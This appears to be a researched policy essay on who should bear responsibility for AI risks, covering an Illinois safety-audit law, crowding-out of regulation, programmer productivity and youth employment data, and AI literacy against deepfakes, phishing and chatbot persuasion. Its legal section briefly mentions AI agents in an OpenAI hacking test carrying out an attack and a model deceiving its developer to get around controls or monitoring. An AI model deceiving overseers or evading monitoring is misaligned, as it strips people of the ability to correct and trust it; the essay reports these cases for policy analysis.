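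An auditor checks whether a developer has done what it said it would do. The developer still chooses its own danger thresholds, so one whose framework is too weak could get a perfect report. That is a serious limitation, but the audit would still catch a developer that promises careful testing and then skips it under pressure from a rival. The attorney general can also seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary.

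Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody faces imminent death or serious injury. The Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, and no account of the attack mentions any of these. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the agents' actions counted as deception. Legislators may want to clarify this.

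The law also gives victims no new right to sue. Wilson Sonsini finds the same bar in New York's law, while California lets employees sue over retaliation. Victims in Illinois can still sue under existing law, but the compensation that Maitra and colleagues want will have to come from somewhere else.

### Whether personal measures crowd out laws

The claim about consequences depends on crowding out, in which one remedy reduces support for another, or attention to it. Maitra and colleagues rely on studies of climate debates, where stories about personal responsibility compete with stories about the system for limited attention. Chater and Loewenstein add that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so the more they assign to individuals, the less they assign to companies.

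In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), learning of a possible green energy nudge made participants less supportive of a carbon tax. One of the studies found the same effect among policymakers. The researchers concluded that the nudge gave people false hope of dealing with climate change cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose.

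Werfel (2017) found something similar among Japanese households. He asked a randomly chosen group to report what they had done to save energy, and they then supported a carbon tax less than the other households did. Those who listed more actions supported it even less. Because the group was chosen at random, the first result is good evidence that reminding people of their own efforts can reduce support for a tax. The second is weaker evidence, because people who listed many actions may have differed in other ways from those who listed few.

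Other research points partly in the opposite direction. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined many studies of whether one environmentally friendly action leads to another. After doing one, people were more likely to say they intended to do more, but slightly less likely to do so and slightly less supportive of environmental policies. An earlier review by Truelove and colleagues (2014) found mixed results for recycling, though more signs of crowding out than of encouragement overall. The claim that small steps lead to larger ones therefore holds for intentions, but these studies give it little support on policy.

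Even a small crowding-out effect can matter if the law would achieve far more than the personal measure. Suppose a warning label would prevent 1% of cases of some harm and a law would prevent 30%. The label does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than about 3.3 percentage points. If the law has no chance of passing, the label is worth adopting because there is nothing to crowd out.

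All of these experiments concern energy and the environment, and they measured what people said about a policy, not whether a legislature passed it. A carbon tax also costs voters money directly, which gives them a reason to prefer a cheaper alternative. Most voters wouldn't notice any cost from an audit of OpenAI. Crowding out is therefore less likely for AI laws that apply to a few large companies, and more likely for a measure that would raise the price of chatbots or take away a product people enjoy.

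The evidence on whether teaching people to protect themselves from AI risks weakens their support for regulation is indirect. Hoes and Gilardi's main experiments tested a different question, whether worry about one danger displaces worry about another. Navigator's polling found that even the heaviest AI users wanted more regulation. That counts against a strong version of the claim, but heavy users differ from other people in many ways, and some might have wanted regulation even more if they had never used AI. A direct test would give half of a group a short course on using AI safely, then ask everyone whether they support a required audit. It could also check whether the course has a different effect when the teacher explains how little the course does about the largest risks.

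The carbon-tax experiments suggest that the explanation would help, and that crowding out depends on what people think a personal measure will solve. Someone who learns to check AI summaries is unlikely to conclude that bioweapons are under control, but a parent who sees a warning on a companion app might well conclude that the company has dealt with the danger to children. Maitra and colleagues' worry is therefore most plausible for companion apps and misinformation, where the personal remedy appears to address the same problem as the law. It is least plausible for loss of control, where hardly anyone thinks better manners or better prompts would be enough.

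### Reasons not to rely on institutions

Institutions can also fail to act. The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that a package of amendments postponed the rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the meantime, an applicant wrongly rejected by such a system can do little to protect herself, because she may not know it was involved.

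Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the same amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In January the Commission had opened an investigation of X under a different law, after manipulated images of this kind from its Grok chatbot appeared on the platform. European institutions thus responded within a year to a vivid and widely condemned harm, while delaying the rules on a less visible one.

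Voluntary commitments by companies are weaker still. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its policy and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable given commercial pressure, but a pledge that lapses when competitors are close gives the least protection when the race is most dangerous. Within days Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The public benefited from that refusal but had no means of preventing Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

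The Illinois law wouldn't have kept the pledge in place, because it lets a large developer change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company would at least have to defend the change in public.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The companies signed together, so none had to go first, which removes part of the collective action problem. But any of them can still stop complying without a penalty, and the others would then have the usual reason to do the same. The accord may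 help modestly if it gives auditors experience before the Illinois requirement begins.

A voluntary code works better when a law backs it. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Mätzler explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law. A company has little to gain by leaving the code, since its legal duties remain.

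Lobbying makes all of this less reliable. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress should pass something similar but that many of its members were captive to special interests, according to the Daily Herald. He was promoting his own law, but Chater and Loewenstein describe the same pattern in the food industry. A few large companies each have a lot to lose from a new rule and can afford lobbyists, while each consumer has too little at stake to spend much time on it, so without outside pressure legislators hear mostly from the companies.

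### Why institutions still need people

Campaigners such as Wiblin can therefore agree that companies and governments must do most of the work, and still say that governments will only do it if enough people insist. How often public pressure succeeds is an empirical question, but this reply doesn't conflict with Maitra and colleagues' argument. They object to asking individuals to fix AI through their own restraint, and a person who writes to her representative about audits is asking the government to fix it. Their criticism applies much more to Gawdat's advice than to Wiblin's.

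The case for institutional responsibility is also compatible with learning the tools. Someone who practises with AI to keep her job isn't shifting responsibility to anyone, as long as her employer and government don't treat her skill as a substitute for severance pay or unemployment benefits.

Institutions need people for information as well as votes. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, and the Illinois law requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents. Illinois also prohibited developers from retaliating against employees who work on such incidents and report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. A team at OpenAI noticed activity on the agents' message board in late May, more than a month before the attack. A regulator could have known about it then only if someone at the company had told them.

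## Does skill with AI protect a person's job and pay?

Shumer and Todd advise people to learn AI tools to stay employable. This advice works only if AI makes people more productive, practice makes them better at using it, and employers reward them for the result. Employers may not reward them even if the first two conditions hold.

Most research on output and practice concerns programmers, who adopted AI early and leave a detailed record of their work. Research on employment covers far more occupations but rarely measures how well individual workers use AI.

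### How much AI adds to a programmer's output

The METR trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI is now mostly of historical interest. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which several generations of models have since replaced.

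METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI cut the original developers' time by an estimated 18% and the new developers' time by an estimated 4%. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so AI may have made no difference in either.

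The true gain is probably larger, because the developers held back the work that AI would have helped with most. Between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls its own data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, using some assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large gains.

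A much bigger effect was found at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests, which are packages of changed code submitted for checking, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period since each developer started using AI, give only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers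 think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that programmers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company was close to an ideal place for AI to succeed. It set no limit on use, and its spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller rise could be chance. Someone who maintains a bank's twenty-year-old payment system should therefore expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

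AI coding tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers saved 40% more changes with tools that complete a line of code, 140% more once they also had agents that work alongside them, and 180% more with agents that work alone. But they started only 50% more projects and issued 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total usage.

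They blame the parts of the job that people still do. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those four weeks shrink to about a week and a half. The whole project still takes 7.4 weeks, so the team completes only 35% more projects a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so developers can't easily replace one with the other. If the price of AI halved relative to that of human effort, they would use only about 19% more AI for each hour of human work. This benefits the people who do the remaining work, as long as that work still needs people.

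Checking is a large part of that work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not increase, but that measure misses many faults. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites more worrying data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, which showed review time, bugs and incidents all growing several times faster than individual output.

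Estimates that AI more than doubles productivity tend to come from people judging their own work or from raw counts of code. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest figures of any group. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. For finished work at an ordinary firm, a gain of 10% to 50% is much easier to defend.

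### Whether practice makes a better user

At He's company, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she first took up AI, and her accumulated use had added roughly another 31% by April 2026. This is the best evidence that practice with AI raises output, and it suggests that someone who gives up on AI after a week has seen less than a third of the benefit.

This isn't conclusive, though, because developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output may partly cause heavy use. The models were also improving in the same months. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each new model by looking for a jump in output after its release. But when they checked a date in August 2025 when no new model came out, they found an equally large jump, so they couldn't say how much of the gain came from better models. Still, heavier users gained more than lighter users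 in the same month, which is hard to explain by better models alone.

Anthropic (2026) looked for the same effect in a sample of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in February. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and four after it also adjusted for country, choice of model and type of use. Experienced users were more likely to refine their work with Claude over several exchanges and less likely to simply delegate it.

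A gap of three to five points is small for half a year or more of experience, and practice may not have caused all of it. People who found Claude useless had probably left before six months, and early adopters may already have been more technically able. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so a user who sounds competent might get a better mark for the same result. Anthropic acknowledges the first two problems. It also has a commercial interest in showing that long-standing customers get more from its product.

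Getting better at using AI is different from getting better at the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers who had to learn Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on finding errors in code. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance.

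Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the size of each.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
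| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Handed over everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have been better learners to begin with. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The main comparison avoids the problem of self-selection because the researchers assigned the assistant at random. Its result also fits earlier research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds that in controlled experiments AI often improves people's performance while they have it, but leaves their ability without it unchanged or worse. The effect depends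 considerably on how people use the AI.

The four people who handed everything over to the AI assistant saved a few minutes at most. Saving an hour on every task over a career may well be worth a lot to an employer, but a junior programmer who learns nothing from those tasks also becomes easier to replace. Asking the assistant to explain its code is an easy precaution, although the 86% score comes from only two people and proves very little.

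### Why faster workers can mean fewer jobs

Even after a large and lasting gain in output, the number of people an occupation employs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 0.5%.

Suppose labour is an industry's only cost, wages stay the same, and competition forces firms to pass all their savings on to customers. If each worker produces A times as much, the price falls to 1/A of what it was. With a price elasticity of e, customers then buy A^e times as much, so the industry needs A^e / A = A^(e − 1) times as many workers.

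| Price elasticity of demand | Output per worker rises 46% | Output per worker doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% fewer jobs | 29% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 21% more jobs | 41% more jobs |

If output per worker doubled, an office of ten would therefore shrink to seven in the first case and grow to fourteen in the second. Tax advisers are probably closer to the first case and programmers to the second. Demirer and colleagues found that people aren't using more apps in total, which is discouraging for programmers, but only slightly, because most of them don't write apps for a marketplace.

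The table is too optimistic because it assumes that labour is the only cost. If half the price of a product pays for other things, such as materials and rent, doubling each worker's output lowers the price by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 54% more. But each unit needs half as much labour, so employment falls by 23% instead of rising by 41%. In this case the elasticity would have to be above 2.4 to keep everyone employed. The AI tools also cost money, which reduces the saving further.

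A person can't change the demand for their occupation's work by practising with AI tools, but they can sometimes choose an occupation where demand is likely to grow. For a student, that choice may matter more than skill with any tool.

### What has happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

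For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now employ 19% fewer of these workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). That gap was 15% in July 2025, and there is no comparable gap among older workers.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, and dismissals didn't increase. Skill with AI can help an applicant compete for the remaining openings, but there are fewer of them. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment held steady or rose, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than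 what people learn on the job. If so, years in the occupation may protect experienced workers whether or not they are skilled with AI.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap, and their results give reasons to doubt it. Without adjustments, employment of young workers did 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. The difference falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree, and to 8 after also adjusting for remote work and interest rates. Chance could explain an 8-point difference. Education may be a separate cause, or it may be the reason these jobs are exposed, since AI is good at what universities teach. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI explanation outright in a critique of an earlier version of the paper.

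Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that working remotely makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. When jobs are ranked on each of these measures, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

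Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work were each associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both at once, the remote-work effect remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. In their example, about one in every 20 new financial analyst posts has gone to a senior person instead of a junior one, compared with carpentry, which is much harder to do from home.

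Timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask also suspects remote work and found no consistent harm to new workers in AI-exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

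But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work alone, using a measure that Lambert and Schindler supplied, the difference fell only from 18 points to 15. The disagreement may come partly from what each team counted. Lambert and Schindler measured who got the new jobs up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people had jobs up to mid-2026, when the gap was still widening. Remote work could have started the decline and AI continued it. Forked Lightning suggests the two are connected, because remote work broke junior office jobs into separate written tasks that a machine could take over. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other American and British studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs from 2022, a date that doesn't favour AI as the explanation.

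The best approach for a 22-year-old looking for work depends on which explanation is right. If AI has replaced beginners' routine tasks, she needs to show that she can do more, and skill with AI might help her do so. If firms have stopped hiring beginners because nobody is in the office to train them, she would do better to look for an employer whose staff work together in person. Because the evidence is so divided, it makes sense to do both.

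### What employers pay for AI skill

Pay has changed less clearly than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were changing how many people they employed, not their base pay, though their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), notes that this excludes bonuses and shares. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Azar and colleagues in which average wages at exposed firms fell by 4.5% and starting wages for junior staff by 6.3%. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. The Danish research is more relevant to whether skill with AI protects pay, because it measured who used AI. It covers only the first two years, when the tools were much weaker, but it doesn't support the idea that using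 AI quickly raises pay.

The higher salaries in job adverts that ask for AI skills, which people who sell AI courses often cite, can greatly overstate how much those skills add to pay. Suppose a bank advertises for an analyst with AI skills at $90,000 and a charity advertises for one without them at $75,000. If the bank pays its other analysts $85,000, then $10,000 of the $15,000 difference comes from working at a bank. At most $5,000 comes from the AI skills, and the bank may be paying some of that for a better analyst who happens to know AI.

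This kind of selection can be strong. In He's research, developers who took up AI early were already outproducing their colleagues by nearly two standard deviations before they started. In a typical bell-shaped distribution, someone two standard deviations above the average outperforms about 98% of people. Anyone who compared early adopters' pay with that of other developers would credit AI for talent the early adopters already had. A fair test would offer AI training to a random half of a group of workers and compare both halves' earnings a year or two later.

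### An advantage that others can copy

Part of the value of a skill comes from other people not having it. In the earlier example, an employer decides to keep eight of the ten analysts in an office. If all ten are equally good, each has an 80% chance of staying. If one of them learns to use AI well and becomes certain to stay, the other nine compete for seven places, and each has about a 78% chance. Her gain of 20 percentage points equals her colleagues' combined loss.

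If the others then learn it too, everyone is back to an 80% chance and has lost the evenings spent practising. Yet none of them can safely stop, because if nine have the skill and one doesn't, all eight places will probably go to the nine. Learning the tools, at first a way to get ahead, is now necessary just to keep up. When demand for the firm's work is weak, learning the tools can even leave the group worse off, because ten faster analysts give the employer a reason to keep seven instead of eight. This is another collective action problem, although the firm's customers benefit from lower prices.

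AI use is already widespread among programmers. In the sample He and colleagues used for their estimates, 451 of 564 developers had taken up AI, and they cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used it daily in 2026. The gains at the company were similar for junior and senior engineers. In earlier research on call centres, consulting and writing, which Shen and Tamkin summarise, less skilled workers gained the most, so AI narrowed the gap between them and the best workers. Using AI no longer makes a programmer stand out, but it might still do so for an accountant in a small town, and Shumer's early start could help her for a few years.

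### How long directing AI stays a scarce skill

The advantage also shrinks if AI needs less directing. METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's first trial, at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than that.

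Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about 13 months. At the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months, that growth would take nearly two years. On the faster trend, after somebody had followed Shumer's programme for six months, models could handle tasks almost three times as long as when she began, and much of what she had learned about breaking work into small steps would be unnecessary.

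Neither projection forecasts when employers will stop needing people to direct AI. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success, and few jobs consist of such problems. Results for old code from He and colleagues show how much less AI can add when the work is messier. The trend has held for a few years but may slow down, and the benchmark can no longer measure how capable the best models are.

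A 50% success rate is also too low for most purposes unless somebody can tell which results are right. Suppose an engineer gives AI a job that would take her 16 hours, checks the result, and does the job herself if the AI failed. If checking takes two hours, she spends ten hours per job on average and saves six. If checking takes eight hours, she saves nothing. Better models would help in either case, but at any given success rate, an engineer who understands the work can check it faster and so gains more from AI. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who handed everything to the assistant missed the chance to develop that understanding.

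## Does understanding AI protect people from fraud, error and dependence?

An engineer who understands her work can catch mistakes in what AI produces. People hope that understanding AI will protect them in daily life too, by helping them recognise a cloned voice, doubt a false answer that sounds confident or avoid relying on a chatbot for everything. AI literacy here means knowing what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use them with judgement.

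To study whether understanding AI protects people, some researchers set a quiz, some ask people to rate their own understanding, and some teach or warn a randomly chosen group and compare it with everyone else. Only the last method avoids self-selection and can show that knowledge protects people.

### What literate users do differently

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Most people assume the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones. In one of the seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question quiz about AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write four assignments for them. A student who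 got ten more answers right was about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale.

Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program can predict whether a joke is funny by matching patterns, but someone who doesn't know this may feel that it has a sense of humour. In one experiment, the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on it reversed for tasks that don't seem distinctively human. The less knowledgeable were also more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, so their interest can't be explained by a belief that it gets things right. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) adds that advertising the "magic" may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

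*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that asked which AI tools people had used. For tools such as image generators and health apps, its model predicts that 50% of people with very low AI literacy had never tried a given tool, compared with 82% of people with very high literacy. For writing assistants like ChatGPT, the figures are 27% and 35%. That gap could be chance, but it became statistically significant with the original study's adjustments, so the link may be weak but real. People who know little about AI therefore seem to try more kinds of AI product, so more products could mislead them. None of these studies measured whether people were harmed.

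AI-literate users can still misjudge their own results. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants got about 13 right, three more than a comparison group working without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. The pattern held in a second experiment with 452 people, in which the researchers paid participants for accurate self-assessments.

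The literacy scale in these experiments relied on people's ratings of their own abilities, so it may have measured confidence as much as knowledge. A quiz like the one the undergraduates took would distinguish the two. The participants also used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Their confidence would have been justified with a model that got all 20 problems right. But users rarely know in advance whether a model will get a particular problem right, so feeling competent with AI is a poor reason not to check its answers.

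### Learning to spot a fake face

Deepfakes are AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues conclude from nine earlier studies that untrained people often do little better than guessing when they try to tell high-quality fake faces from photographs. Evidence on training people to spot deepfakes used to be thin. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), Bray and colleagues found no study that had tested such training with a suitable experimental design, and their own participants gained almost nothing from learning which flaws to look for.

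Guo and colleagues had better results. They catalogued the visible flaws in 500 fake faces from five image generators, then used the catalogue to train people in an online experiment with 524 participants. Accuracy improved significantly in most conditions, and lessons about one generator tended to help more than general lessons. Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test and showed no significant decline. About a third didn't return, and those who did may have been more interested.

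The flaws change from one generator to the next. Badly drawn teeth gave away some faces from each of the three older generators, but none of the 100 from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or the 100 from GPT-5. One older generator left tiny oval or diamond patterns on the skin, which people can see clearly only if they enlarge the picture. Newer fakes weren't always harder to detect, but Guo and colleagues used the generators' output as it came, whereas a scammer can make ten faces and use one without an obvious flaw.

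Accuracy can also improve while false alarms, in which people reject real photographs, become more common. Suppose training raises the share of fakes that people catch from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of real photos they reject from 20% to 30%. In a test with equal numbers of each, accuracy improves from 65% to 75%. On a dating site where 20 of 1,000 profile photos are fake, the same training catches six more fakes and leads people to reject 98 more genuine users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fake would do. A bank officer about to approve a loan should accept many false alarms to catch a fake, but someone scrolling through holiday pictures has no reason to.

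### Phishing training and its alternatives

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. AI can write them fluently in any language, so the old advice to look for spelling mistakes is becoming less useful. The closest evidence on whether training would help comes from trials in which employers send ordinary phishing emails to their own staff as a test.

Studies of phishing training are discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large company showed half of the participants a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. A specialist firm had designed the page according to published guidelines. In that half, 801 participants clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that such training helps somewhat, but only by periodically reminding people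 of the threat. Employees rarely read the material, and even the most susceptible mostly knew what phishing was but weren't paying attention when the email arrived.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system over eight months. Staff who received training after a mistake failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than staff who received none. Recently completing the annual security course made no significant difference.

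Even much better training would do little to protect an organisation that one stolen password can compromise. Suppose each of 100 employees has a 10% chance of falling for an email, independently of the others. The attacker is then almost certain to fool at least one. If training halves each person's risk to 5%, the attacker still has a 99.4% chance of fooling at least one. The same training would halve the risk for someone at home who has only her own account to defend.

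Changing the system doesn't depend on everyone staying alert. If a mail filter stops nine in ten phishing emails, nobody has to judge the ones it blocks. A physical security key checks a website's address and won't log its owner in to a fake site, however convincing the page looks. A firm can require a second person to confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by phoning a number already on file.

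Households can use the last idea too. Someone who gets a desperate call that sounds like her grandson can hang up and ring him on his usual number. This would work even against a perfect copy of his voice, because she doesn't have to recognize the fake. But she needs to know that voices can be cloned, or she would see no reason to call back. Teaching this habit would probably do more good than an hour of practice with fake recordings, and the lesson wouldn't go out of date when the fakes improved.

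### Persuasive chatbots and warnings

Scammers want money or passwords, but a chatbot can also change what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters in text chats about British policies. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had voted on which issues to argue and had each done about eight hours of paid research.

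AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It replied within a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants could barely detect false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that their partner had made things up.

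Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is modest, but it came from a single chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and many people talk to chatbots every day.

The participants weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine, so these experiments can't show whether knowing would have protected them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had tested that in July 2024 for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw the message labelled as the work of an AI model, some as the work of a human expert, and some without a label. Nearly all of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages moved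 opinion by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, covers experiments in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when they thought AI had written it. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed. Labels may be useful for other reasons, such as letting readers avoid AI-written text.

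Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans chatted with an AI instructed to change their political views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra effect.

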